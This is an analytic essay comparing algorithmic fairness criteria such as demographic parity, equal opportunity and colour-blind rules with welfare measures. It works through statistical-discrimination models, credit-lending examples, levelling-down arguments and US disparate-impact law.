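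Komiyama and Shimao measure welfare for both the firm and the applicants in dollars of income, so a dollar of profit counts as much as a dollar of pay. Economists often defend this by arguing that a government can redistribute money afterwards through taxes and benefits. The defence is weaker when the government doesn't do so, or when the applicants are much poorer than the firm's owners.

The firm's decisions also affect people who are neither applicants nor owners. A badly trained surgeon harms patients, and taxpayers may have to cover the losses of a failing lender. The 70% equilibrium has 9 unqualified acceptances per 100 applicants, and the 40% equilibrium has none. If each unqualified acceptance harmed outsiders by more than about 9.2 units, the 40% equilibrium would be better for society as a whole, even though fewer people are qualified in it. Theorem 1 would still be true of the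 firm and its applicants, but it would not be enough to determine which equilibrium a government should prefer.

Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, give priority to outsiders' interests. In their model, society chooses a rule for deciding whom to imprison, and people decide whether to commit crimes. Groups differ in their alternatives to crime, such as legal jobs. Society's goal is to minimize the overall crime rate. Equal error rates across groups are consistent with that goal, but other popular fairness criteria are not. This result depends on the goal as well as on how people respond, so it does not contradict Komiyama and Shimao's finding that equalized odds had the lowest welfare.

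The account also gives everyone the firm rejects a payoff of zero before effort costs. This is harmless if zero represents the same alternative for everyone, such as the simpler job in Coate and Loury's model. It is less accurate if qualified people can use their skills elsewhere. In the 40% equilibrium, the firm rejects 24 qualified people per 100 applicants, and the account treats their effort as wasted. If each of them could instead get something worth more than a sixth of the value of acceptance, the reward for effort under the strict standard would exceed 0.5, more than half the group would qualify, and the firm would start to accept unclear results. The 40% equilibrium would no longer exist. The model therefore has to include outside options before one calculates the equilibrium, because adding them to the account afterwards would miss their effect on effort.

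### Extra weight for the worse-off

A plain sum is indifferent to who receives a gain. Alpha fairness, the family of welfare functions that Chen and colleagues used, gives more weight to gains for people who have less. If *u_i* is the expected utility of person *i*, the function is

*W*_α = [1/(1 − α)] × Σ *u_i*^(1 − α),

or the sum of the logarithms of the utilities when α = 1. At α = 0, it is the ordinary total. As α grows, the worst-off person counts for more and more, until in the limit nobody else matters.

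Suppose a university has one place left. The first candidate has a utility of 2 and would gain 1 from admission, while the second has a utility of 1 and would gain 0.8. Admitting the first raises total utility more. With α = 1, however, admitting the first adds log(3/2), or 0.41, to welfare and admitting the second adds log(1.8), or 0.59, so the second gets the place.

Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning to two groups, one of which starts from a lower level of utility. They fixed the number of people to select and chose those whose selection would raise *W*_α most. In the first of three cases, modelled on job interviews, members of the disadvantaged group benefit somewhat less from selection. In the second, modelled on university admission, some of them benefit more than anyone else. In the third, modelled on mortgages, some of them are harmed because they default and lose their homes.

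Demographic parity usually corresponded to an α below 1. In the job interview case with 60% of candidates selected, for example, the best selection had equal rates for both groups at α = 0.833. At α = 1, a widely used benchmark, the best selection often included a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group, so someone who accepts that benchmark would often find demographic parity too weak. The mortgage case differed because equal rates could require loans that would harm the borrowers. When the lender had to select 80% of applicants, no value of α led to parity.

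They also tested a criterion they call equalized odds, but their definition covers only qualified people, which makes it what Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. When there were fewer places than qualified people, equal opportunity generally corresponded to a smaller α than demographic parity did, which means less concern for the worse-off. When the number of places equalled the number of qualified people, the rule could satisfy equal opportunity only by selecting exactly the qualified people, so the criterion reflected no concern for fairness beyond accuracy.

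These results do not carry over directly to the game with effort, because Chen and colleagues' model leaves out the firm's profit and applicants' effort responses, and assumes that qualified people are selected first within each group. Alpha fairness could not change the ranking of the two unconstrained equilibria, since every applicant has a higher expected payoff at the 70% rate. It can matter when a constraint helps some applicants and harms others.

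It also requires choosing where zero lies on the utility scale. The function is undefined for utilities of zero or less, so Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility if necessary. The constant can affect who is selected. If both university candidates started with 10 more units, admitting the first would add 0.080 and admitting the second 0.070, so the first would again get the place.

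The choice of groups can also affect the result. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) calculates an alpha-fair score within each group and then combines the group scores in the same way. For most values of α, this gives a different allocation from treating everyone as one population. A contribution to *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) instead proposes training classifiers to maximize a single welfare function. It reports that a suitable α can produce a desired degree of parity across several groups at once.

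### Narrower measures

Some researchers use "social welfare" to mean a simple count. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of truly qualified people the classifier accepts. By that measure, the forced rule in the table, which accepts 38.5 qualified people, is far better than accepting passes only, which accepts 16. The forced rule is also better in the full account if the firm loses 2 units on each unqualified acceptance. If the firm lost 4, the count would stay the same, but welfare per 100 applicants would fall to −44 under the forced rule, against 24 under the strict one. The count also leaves out what applicants spend, so Lv and colleagues have to report separately their proof that hiding a fairness constraint from applicants makes them spend more trying to meet it.

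*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) measures social welfare by the number of applicants who accept a job. This suits its model, in which firms hire only people who pass an interview, value every hire equally and compete for the same candidates. Applicants make no effort in the model, so the measure does not need to account for it. In the running example, accepting everyone would rank first on the same measure.

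A measure can also focus on one kind of loss. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), for example, measures the burden that standards designed to resist gaming place on qualified people.

In later work, *Strategic best-response fairness framework for fair machine learning* (2025), Shimao, Khern-Am-Nuai and colleagues examine whether an algorithm leads groups that start out identical to behave identically at equilibrium, rather than how much welfare it produces. Two groups that both ended up at the 40% rate would meet this standard equally well as two groups at 70%, although welfare is more than four times as high at 70%.

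Patty and Penn (2023) show in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* that statistical fairness criteria have no general connection with welfare-based ones, although some pairs coincide under particular conditions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives such conditions for equalized odds. If each outcome is worth the same in every group, and acceptance changes the utility of both qualified and unqualified people, then equalized odds is equivalent to equal average utility across groups among qualified people and also among unqualified people.

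Groups can meet that condition and still differ in average welfare. Suppose effort costs range from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 2 in group B, and the firm accepts passes and unclear results from both groups. In either group, people who qualify gain 0.65 on average after subtracting effort costs, and people who do not qualify gain 0.3. But only 35% of group B find the effort worthwhile, compared with 70% of group A, so the average gain is 0.42 in group B and 0.545 in group A.

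## Why a smaller gap between groups can go with lower welfare

In the running example with the three-result test, suppose groups A and B are equally large and start at different equilibria. The gaps between the groups can close in two ways.

| | Qualified (A / B) | Accepted (A / B) | Qualification gap | Acceptance gap | Welfare per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% / 40% | 79% / 16% | 30 points | 63 points | 0.65 |
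| B moves up | 70% / 70% | 79% / 79% | 0 | 0 | 1.065 |
| A moves down | 40% / 40% | 16% / 16% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The true positive rate gap, 60 points at the start, also closes in both cases. The last two rows therefore score the same on gaps, although welfare rises by about 0.41 in one and falls by the same amount in the other. This is possible because a gap measures the difference between two groups and not how well off either of them is.

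### Levelling down

Philosophers call the change in the last row levelling down, meaning that inequality falls because the better-off lose and nobody gains. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods do this because their designers define fairness as a smaller gap between groups with the least possible loss of accuracy. In one of their examples, a cancer screening system misses more cancers in one group and can't do better there with the available data, so its designers can equalize detection rates only by making it miss more cancers in the other group.

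The objection is older in moral philosophy, where Derek Parfit named it the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that a change that reduces inequality by harming some people and helping no one is an improvement in at least one respect. Many people find that absurd. Egalitarians can reply that such a change may still be worse overall, because equality is only one of the things they value. Someone who ranks rules by the gap alone cannot give this reply.

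Special concern for the worse-off does not require levelling down either. The alpha-fair welfare functions described earlier give extra weight to people who have less, but they still rise whenever anyone gains and fall whenever anyone loses. For any finite α, they rank the equilibrium with both groups at 40% below the starting point.

American courts have sometimes accepted levelling down, as in two Supreme Court cases that Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of opening them to Black and white residents together. Since nobody could use the pools, the majority saw no unequal treatment. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the Court said that a government can cure unequal treatment either by extending a benefit to the excluded group or by withdrawing it from the favoured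 one. The Jackson case shows why many people consider withdrawal inadequate. Black residents gained no pool they could use, and they could see from the closure that the city preferred having no public pools to integrating them.

Mittelstadt and colleagues do not rule out levelling down in every case, but they object that researchers seldom measure or report what they would need to justify it. They propose minimum rates instead, such as requiring a screening system to detect at least a given share of cancers in every group. In the running example, requiring the firm to accept at least 90% of qualified applicants in each group would exclude the equilibrium where it accepts only 40% of them, while requiring equal rates would not.

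Whether a rule levels up or down can depend on the groups' relative sizes. Masters (2013), in *Statistical discrimination from composition effects in the market for low-skilled workers*, found that colour-blind hiring always eliminates racial disparities in a model where firms rely on imperfect interviews. A colour-blind rule would also close the gap in the running example, either by raising B or by lowering A. At the starting point, accepting unclear results from everyone would gain the firm 24 units for every 100 applicants from A and lose it 12 for every 100 from B. If A makes up more than a third of applicants, the firm accepts unclear results, effort becomes more worthwhile in B, and B moves up to 70%. If A makes up less than a third, the firm rejects unclear results, and A moves down to 40%.

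### Stricter limits on a classifier

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, showed that tightening a fairness constraint can fail to help anyone, including the disadvantaged group. They studied a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary through the data and gives a positive decision to everyone on one side. They measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who get a positive decision. They also counted the classifier's owner as a third party who wants the lowest possible training loss, a measure of how badly the boundary fits the data.

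The fairness constraint limits how strongly group membership can correlate with people's distance from the boundary. A smaller tolerance, ε, makes this limit stricter. Researchers use the constraint as a proxy for equal rates because it is easier to compute with.

Hu and Chen then reduced ε step by step and tracked what happened to each person. Over some ranges, the boundary moves and the owner's loss rises, but everyone gets the same decision as before. At certain values of ε, one person's decision changes. Sometimes that person loses a positive decision, which leaves one group worse off, the other no better off, and the owner with a higher loss. The earlier classifier then Pareto dominates the later one, meaning that it is at least as good for every party and better for some. Someone who always prefers the smaller ε will therefore sometimes choose the dominated classifier.

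The same pattern appeared in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records, with women and men as the two groups. As the fairness constraint became stricter, each group's share of positive decisions rose at some points and fell at others. Some classifiers with stricter constraints were worse for both groups than classifiers with looser ones.

A smaller gap can go with lower welfare partly because the constraint applies to average distances from the boundary, while people care about which side of it they are on. A new boundary can bring the two averages closer by moving nearer to rejected people without accepting them, or by leaving previously accepted people on the rejected side. Constraining acceptance rates directly might remove some of the harm, but not all of it, since the lender in the first example met equalized odds exactly by lending less to group A and no more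 to group B.

Hu and Chen's welfare measure has the same weakness as the simple counts described earlier, because accepting everyone would score highest. Their model also treats people's characteristics as fixed, so nobody in it decides whether to become qualified. The results therefore describe how a constraint affects a given set of applicants.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) responds to this kind of result by proposing that classifiers equalize the groups' welfare instead of their rates. This constrains something people care about, but it still constrains only the gap between groups, so a classifier can also satisfy it by making the better-off group worse off.

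### Loans that lower credit scores

In the running example, acceptance always benefits the applicant. Where borrowers can default, as in Chen and colleagues' mortgage case, a rule that increases lending to a group may harm it. In the credit model that Liu and colleagues published in 2018, the average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σ π(*x*) τ(*x*) Δ(*x*),

where π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, τ(*x*) is the probability that the lender accepts someone with that score, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change in the borrower's score. In their simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan is more cautious, and needs a chance of at least 80%.

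The bank would refuse people between those two thresholds, even though a loan would help them on average. A fairness criterion does good if it makes the bank lend to them, but does harm if it also makes the bank lend to people well below the lower threshold. An invented group of 100 people illustrates both effects.

| Chance of repayment | Number of people | Expected change in score from a loan |
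|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 |
| 75% | 30 | +18.75 |
| 40% | 50 | −60 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends only to the first 20 people, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Demographic parity reduces the acceptance gap to zero by requiring the bank to match another group's acceptance rate. If that rate is 50%, the average rises by 16.1 points. At 70%, it rises by only 4.1, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm because the group would have done better without the constraint. At 80%, it falls by 1.9, which they call active harm.

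Their simulation used the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had analysed, restricted to Black and white borrowers, with Black borrowers making up 18% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending had about the same effect on that average, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the rules lowered the average, because the bank was so cautious with everyone that equalising approval rates did not lead it to lend to people with scores low enough to reduce the average.

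Demographic parity is most likely to cause harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less money by lending too much to a few people than by giving up profitable loans to the majority.

Equal opportunity, by contrast, can make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would under no constraint. This can happen if the group's scores are so unequal that it has a lower acceptance rate than the other group but a higher true positive rate. To close the gap in true positive rates, the bank has to turn away more of the group's good borrowers.

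Liu and colleagues also found conditions that favour fairness criteria. If the bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends the group too little to begin with, so a fairness constraint can help in more cases. They suggest that a bank that wants to help a disadvantaged group could do so more directly by choosing the cutoff that raises the group's average score most, subject to a limit on lost profit. That cutoff doesn't depend on the other group's acceptance rate.

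An average credit score is only a partial measure of welfare, since people also value what they do with the money. In this model, as in Hu and Chen's, nobody chooses their level of effort based on the cutoff. Neither paper can therefore show whether a constraint would lead more people to become qualified, which might outweigh the harms reported, or fewer, which would add to them.

### When total welfare favours unequal treatment

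In Coate and Loury's game, a gap between two identical groups is wasteful because one group could do better without making the other worse off. Norman (2003), in *Statistical Discrimination and Efficiency*, found that a planner who wanted only to maximize total welfare might still prefer to keep such a gap. If one group specializes in skilled work and the other in unskilled work, group membership becomes a better guide to who has the skills, so fewer people end up in the wrong job. But training then takes more effort, because people who find it difficult must train if they belong to the skilled group, while people in the other group who would find it easy do not.

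The running example illustrates the trade-off if the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose there are 100 people in group A, 100 in group B, and 100 skilled jobs, and the planner can decide who makes the effort. As before, a qualified person in a skilled job adds 2 units to total welfare and an unqualified one subtracts 1.

| | Half of each group trains | All of A trains, none of B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in skilled jobs | 80 | 100 |
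| Unqualified people in skilled jobs | 20 | 0 |
| Welfare before effort costs | 140 | 200 |
| Effort costs | 25 | 50 |
| **Total welfare** | **115** | **150** |

When half of each group trains, 40 people pass the test, and the planner has to fill the other 60 jobs from 90 people with unclear results, a third of whom are unqualified. Specialization makes the test unnecessary. It adds 60 units of welfare by matching people to jobs better, while the extra effort it requires subtracts 25. If effort reduced welfare by more than 2.4 times as much, equal treatment would have the higher total.

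Specialization benefits the firm but leaves applicants as a whole worse off. Under equal treatment, each group gets 37.5 units after effort costs and the firm gets 40. Under specialization, A gets 50, B gets nothing and the firm gets 100. B's members lose their entire payoff because of a group label unrelated to their abilities. The planner could just as well have chosen B for the skilled jobs.

This is a serious objection to using total welfare as the only standard. Ranking by the total can favour an outcome that shuts a group out of good jobs for the sake of better information, just as ranking by the gap can favour one in which nobody gains. Supporters of the total could answer that the firm's extra profit is large enough to compensate B. But the total is just as high if nobody pays the compensation, and money might not make up for exclusion because of race or sex.

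Norman's result concerns a planner who chooses the best arrangement for a whole economy, so it does not mean that discrimination in actual labour markets is efficient. The gaps that arise in a market may bring high effort costs, poor matches or both. Moro and Norman (2003) showed that identical groups can also specialize in a competitive market, where parity may require lowering the dominant group's welfare.

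### What a gap can show

Calculating the acceptance gap requires only the number of applicants and acceptances in each group. Calculating social welfare also requires the value of acceptance, the firm's gains and losses, the distribution of effort costs and a model of how people respond. An error in any of these can change the result, and outsiders such as regulators or rejected applicants rarely have the data. The acceptance gap has the largest practical advantage over welfare because the true positive rate gap and the qualification gap both depend on how many rejected applicants were qualified. A firm cannot observe this directly if it never saw those applicants at work or lent them money.

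Total welfare can also hide what happens to a small group. If B makes up 5% of applicants and is stuck at the 40% equilibrium while A is at 70%, welfare is 1.024 per applicant, or 96% of what it would be with both groups at 70%. Yet welfare per member of B is less than a quarter of welfare per member of A, and the acceptance gap is 63 points regardless of B's size.

A gap is therefore useful as a sign that something needs investigation, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that use. In the game, a gap between groups with the same costs and the same test is evidence of a coordination failure. But closing the gap is a problematic goal, because a firm can close it without correcting the failure. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more sceptical and calls the link between an algorithm's statistical properties and people's actual outcomes "nebulous" at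 best. On that view, even a well-measured gap needs to be checked against what later happened to those people.

### Acceptance ratios in American law

American employment law uses gaps roughly this way, as a reason to investigate. Under disparate impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even without intending to discriminate. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted guidelines that include the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If the ratio is below 80%, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact.

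Even when the ratio is low, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The other side can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The guidelines also allow for statistical evidence, since a few decisions can change the ratio a lot when there are few applicants.

Because the rule uses a ratio, it can rank cases differently from the acceptance gap. Acceptance rates of 2% and 1% fail the test with a gap of one percentage point, while rates of 98% and 79% pass it with a gap of 19 points. Like the gap, the ratio doesn't show whether acceptance rates are high or low. A firm that accepts 79% of A and 16% of B has a ratio of 20%. It could reach 80% by raising its acceptance rate for B to 63.2% or by cutting its rate for A to 20%.

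The Supreme Court set a limit on the second kind of response in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters, and the pass rates of Black and Hispanic candidates were about half those of white candidates, far below the four-fifths threshold. Fearing a lawsuit, the city threw out the results and promoted nobody. The Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the low ratio alone did not give the city a strong basis in evidence to believe it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

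The federal government has since withdrawn much of its support for the doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to eliminate this form of liability as far as the law allowed (Executive Order 14281). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations for organizations that receive federal funds.

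The order did not withdraw the 1978 guidelines, and a president cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991, so workers can sue over it without the government's help. States can also enforce their own laws, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in the same month as the Justice Department's change. The order has mainly changed who investigates a low ratio. Workers who must sue on their own depend even more on evidence they can gather without a firm's internal data, which is a practical argument for acceptance rates.

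### Inequality within groups and control over the objective

Both sides of the argument so far compare groups or add up everyone's gains. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue that common definitions of fairness overlook other kinds of inequality. They mainly criticize predictive parity, which requires that the people a firm accepts from each group be equally successful on average. They object that it permits any inequality based on "merit", meaning whatever serves the firm's goals, and that it leaves out inequality outside the decision, which unequal treatment might help to offset. Their third objection is that comparing groups overlooks inequality within them. The first objection does not apply to demographic parity, which makes no reference to merit, but the third applies to all the gaps discussed here.

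Closing a gap between groups can lower welfare, as an example with two equally large groups shows. Members of the first have a merit of 0, 1, 2 or 3 in equal numbers, and members of the second have a merit of 1 or 2, also in equal numbers. The firm wants to accept everyone with a merit of at least 1. The people it accepts then have an average merit of 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, which violates predictive parity. To make the averages equal, the firm rejects everyone in the second group whose merit is 1. These people are the less successful half of their group and a quarter of the whole population. They lose out, and nobody gains. If each person's outcome is their merit plus 1 for being accepted, the average outcome falls from 2.375 to 2.125, and its variance rises from about 1.2 to 1.6.

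Kasy and Abebe also compared gaps between groups using data on Compas, a risk score used in American courts. Among defendants rated medium or high risk in a scenario that adjusted scores by race, 67% of Black defendants and 55% of white defendants reoffended, a gap of 12 points. With the actual scores, the gap was 4 points, so the actual scores were fairer by predictive parity. But the estimated difference in average jail time between Black and white defendants was larger with the actual scores, at more than 23 days, compared with about 12 days in the adjusted scenario. These jail estimates depend on the strong assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, differences in scores are as good as random.

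Kasy and Abebe propose instead to estimate how a rule changes the distribution of outcomes people care about, such as income or time in jail, across the whole population. This assessment can include gaps between demographic groups, total welfare, and overall inequality. The analyst has to choose which measures to use and how much weight to give each person, and Kasy and Abebe want those choices made openly.

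They also ask who gets to choose what an algorithm maximizes. One can work backwards from a firm's decisions to the welfare weights that would make those decisions best for society, as Hu and Chen do to interpret classifiers. At the 40% equilibrium of the running example, the firm rejects 42 applicants with unclear results. Accepting them would reduce its profit by 12 units and benefit the applicants by 42. Rejecting them is therefore best only if a unit of benefit to these applicants counts for less than about 0.29 units of profit. With the equal weights that Komiyama and Shimao use, accepting them would raise welfare even if nobody changed their effort.

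## What each fairness criterion does to effort and welfare

If the firm rejects unclear results from one group but accepts them from another, a fairness criterion may lead it to accept them from both. But the firm can often comply in more than one way, and its choice can affect effort. A criterion that raises a group's true and false positive rates equally leaves the group's effort unchanged, while one that raises the false positive rate more makes effort less worthwhile.

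### One standard for everyone

Coate and Loury describe the colour-blind rule as the simplest remedy. In their model the test works the same way in both groups, so a common standard gives everyone the same reward. Equal shares of both groups then become qualified, and employers have no reason to think less of either group. They set the rule aside only because they doubted that a regulator could enforce it, since the regulator would need to see everything the employer knew about each applicant. They give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions.

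Komiyama and Shimao object that a common standard gives equal rewards only if the signal works equally well for both groups. They state in Proposition 2 that the groups' qualification rates can differ under a colour-blind rule, and support this with two examples.

In one example, unqualified majority applicants score 0 on average and qualified ones score 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The minority's scores follow the same pattern but are 10 points higher. The minority is so small that the firm sets its cutoff to suit the majority, at about 0.5. Effort then raises a majority applicant's chance of acceptance from 31% to 69%, a gain of 38 percentage points. Minority applicants are almost certain to clear the cutoff whatever they do, so hardly any of them make the effort. A 10-point shift is extreme, but even a 1-point shift would reduce the minority's gain from effort to 24 percentage points.

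In the other example, the classifier combines two features, one informative about the majority and the other about the minority, and the minority's feature has ten times as much noise. With a cutoff halfway between the averages for qualified and unqualified applicants, effort raises the chance of acceptance by 38 percentage points for majority applicants but only 4 for minority applicants.

In the example with shifted scores, nearly all minority applicants get in without effort, and the firm bears the loss. In the example with noisy scores, minority applicants who make the effort gain almost nothing from it.

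Using the same rule for two groups can also favour one of them, even when both are equally easy to assess. Liu and colleagues (2019) study two equally large groups in which a straight line through the data perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people, but the line runs in a different direction for each group. Suppose the lines are 60 degrees apart, acceptance is worth 0.9 and effort costs are uniform from 0 to 1. If the firm uses group A's line for everyone, 90% of A and 30% of B become qualified. If it uses a line halfway between the two, 60% of each group become qualified.

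That balanced outcome is an unstable equilibrium. A firm that gains more from a qualified applicant than it loses on an unqualified one chooses the line that suits the group with more qualified members, so a small lead for either group grows. If the loss is larger than the gain, the firm chooses the line that suits the group with fewer qualified members. That group then makes more effort and overtakes the other, so the firm switches lines and the cycle repeats.

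A separate line for each group would bring both groups to 90%. But when signals are noisy even within a group, the low equilibria described earlier can return under separate rules. Liu and colleagues simulated this with the 2003 credit scores. When costs were uniform, separate rules raised the qualification rates of white and Asian applicants and lowered those of Black and Hispanic applicants, though by less than 3 percentage points. With other cost distributions, the effects were much larger and depended on the groups' starting rates.

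### Demographic parity and the patronizing equilibrium

In the running example, suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants and everyone takes the same three-result test. Group A starts at the 70% equilibrium, where the firm accepts 79% of applicants, and group B starts at the 40% equilibrium, where it accepts 16%. A regulator then requires the firm to accept both groups at the same rate.

To close the gap in acceptance rates, the firm can accept more applicants from B or fewer from A. It will start by accepting B applicants with unclear results, but that raises B's acceptance rate only to 58%. To close the rest of the gap, it must either accept B applicants who failed or reject A applicants with unclear results. In a pool of 1,000, narrowing the gap by one percentage point means accepting one more failing applicant from B, which loses the firm 2 units, or rejecting nine applicants from A.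 Those nine would bring in 0.47 units each on average, or 4.2 in total, so the firm prefers to accept the failing applicant. If B made up more than about 19% of applicants, the firm would prefer to reject applicants from A.

Of every 100 B applicants, 42 fail, and the firm must accept 21 of them to reach 79 acceptances. Someone in B who makes no effort now has a 30% chance of an unclear result, which gets them in, and a 70% chance of failing, after which half are accepted. Their total chance of getting in is therefore 65%. Someone who makes the effort is certain to get in, so the reward for effort is 0.35, and the share of B that qualifies drops from 40% to 35%. With fewer qualified applicants, the firm has to accept a larger share of those who fail, which shrinks the reward again. The qualification rate falls to 32%, then 31%, and settles at 30%.

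A little algebra shows why it stops there. Let π_A and π_B be the two qualification rates and *a* the share of B's failing applicants whom the firm accepts. It rejects only people who fail, so equal acceptance rates require

0.7(1 − π_B)(1 − *a*) = 0.7(1 − π_A).

The reward in A is 0.7, so π_A = 0.7. In B it is 0.7(1 − *a*), so π_B = π_A(1 − *a*). Substituting this into the parity condition gives

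π_B(1 − π_B) = π_A(1 − π_A),

which has two solutions, π_B = π_A and π_B = 1 − π_A. The minority's rate can therefore be 70% or 30%.

At 70%, the firm treats the two groups identically and parity doesn't reduce its payoff. But this equilibrium is unstable. If the firm believed that only 69% of B were qualified, it would accept a few failing applicants to equalize acceptance rates, 68% would then qualify, and the qualified share would keep falling until it reached the patronizing equilibrium at 30%.

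Coate and Loury proved that this is the only stable outcome in their version of the example if the majority's rate is above 50% and the minority is small enough. Parity reduces the minority's rate whenever the two unconstrained rates add up to more than 100%, as 70% and 40% do. In their own illustration, the minority's rate falls less, from 49% to 44%. If the regulator later withdrew the requirement in the running example, the firm would go back to accepting only passes, B would return to 40%, and the minority would lose its higher acceptance rate.

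Coate and Loury's Proposition 4 extends the result from a test with three outcomes to smooth signals, and Komiyama and Shimao restate it as their Proposition 3. They add that unequal equilibria arise when the minority is small and the classifier very accurate, because the firm then loses less by admitting a few unqualified minority applicants than by turning away many qualified majority ones.

### Whose welfare the patronizing equilibrium harms

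| Per member of group B | Before parity | Patronizing equilibrium | Parity with equal qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification rate | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Acceptance rate | 16% | 79% | 79% |
| Applicants' net gain | 0.08 | 0.745 | 0.545 |
| Firm's net gain | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.52 |
| Social welfare | 0.24 | 0.065 | 1.065 |

The average payoff of group B's applicants rises from 0.08 to 0.745. This is more than they would get if 70% of them qualified, because just as many get in and fewer make the effort. No one in B loses. The payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.8 for someone with an effort cost of 0.2, and from 0 to 0.7 for someone with an effort cost of 0.9. The majority's payoffs stay the same.

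The firm used to earn 0.16 on each B applicant and now loses 0.68, a change of 0.84, while the applicant gains 0.665. With Komiyama and Shimao's equal weights on profit and applicants' gains, welfare per member of B falls by 0.175. It would rise if a unit of the minority's gains counted for more than about 1.26 units of profit. The acceptance gap has fallen from 63 points to zero, while the qualification gap has grown from 30 points to 40.

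Coate and Loury judge affirmative action by whether it ends the negative stereotype, so they call it a failure in this case, where it makes the stereotype more accurate. That may also matter to applicants in ways the payoffs omit, for instance if other employers judge them by their group's record, or if they could have used the skills elsewhere. Fang and Moro attribute the minority's gain to the model's fixed wages, under which a more favourable standard can only benefit the group. In Moro and Norman's model, where employers compete for workers on pay, the policy can make its intended beneficiaries worse off.

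### When parity ends the stereotype

Parity allows unequal standards only if two different standards can produce the same acceptance rate, as they can in the running example. Suppose the firm accepts every applicant who passes or gets an unclear result, and some who fail.

| Share of failing applicants accepted | Reward for effort | Qualification rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
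| 57% | 0.3 | 30% | 79% |
| 29% | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.7 | 70% | 79% |

A stricter standard excludes some people, but it also leads more people to put in the effort to qualify, and qualified people do better on the test. Between the last two rows, the acceptance rate rises because the increase in effort outweighs the stricter standard.

Coate and Loury's Proposition 2 gives a condition that rules this out. If raising the standard always lowers the acceptance rate after applicants adjust their effort, then each acceptance rate corresponds to only one standard. Groups with equal acceptance rates would therefore face the same standard and make the same effort, and the firm would hold the same beliefs about them. The regulator could then withdraw the requirement without changing the firm's behaviour.

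As a rough rule, parity will end the stereotype if the signal is only weakly related to effort, or if even the largest possible reward would not make the effort worthwhile for the average person. When costs are uniformly distributed starting at zero, it is enough that the lowest signal is less than twice as common among unqualified people as among qualified ones, or that the largest reward is below the average cost. The running example meets neither condition, because only unqualified people can get the lowest signal and the largest reward, 0.7, exceeds the average cost of 0.5.

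Suppose instead that acceptance is worth 0.7 to applicants, the firm loses 1.5 on each unqualified acceptance and the minority is 5% of the pool. The largest reward is now 0.49, just below the average cost. Without a constraint, the equilibria are at 49% and 28%. When parity takes effect, the firm still has to accept some failing minority applicants, but the chance of getting in with an unclear result now does more to encourage effort. The minority's rate rises from 28% to 35%, then to 38%, and approaches 49%. The equation also has a solution at 51%, but no standard can produce that rate.

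Equal beliefs don't guarantee high qualification rates. Coate and Loury warn in a footnote that employers might come to think less of the majority instead of more of the minority, which could leave both groups worse off. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, find similar risks in a model where an institution's selections change the groups' qualifications over time. Parity can keep groups unequal when they would otherwise have become equal, and where it does bring equality, the groups may settle at worse qualifications.

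The stage at which parity applies also matters. *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017) describes a market with temporary and permanent jobs, and imposes parity only on hiring for the temporary ones. The groups then reach the same position in the permanent market, and everyone does at least as well there as in the unequal equilibria. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017) attributes this to reputation. Members of a group with a better reputation find it easier to invest in skills, and fair access to temporary jobs lets the disadvantaged group build that reputation. The firm in the running example has no second stage, so a minority applicant who is hired without effort never faces a later employer who can demand more.

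In *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022), parity always leads the previously underrepresented group to make more effort than it would without the constraint. Candidates there compete for a limited number of places, and under parity they compete against similar people. A firm that must fill a fixed share of places from each group can still reject the weakest candidates in both, so effort still improves a candidate's chances of selection.

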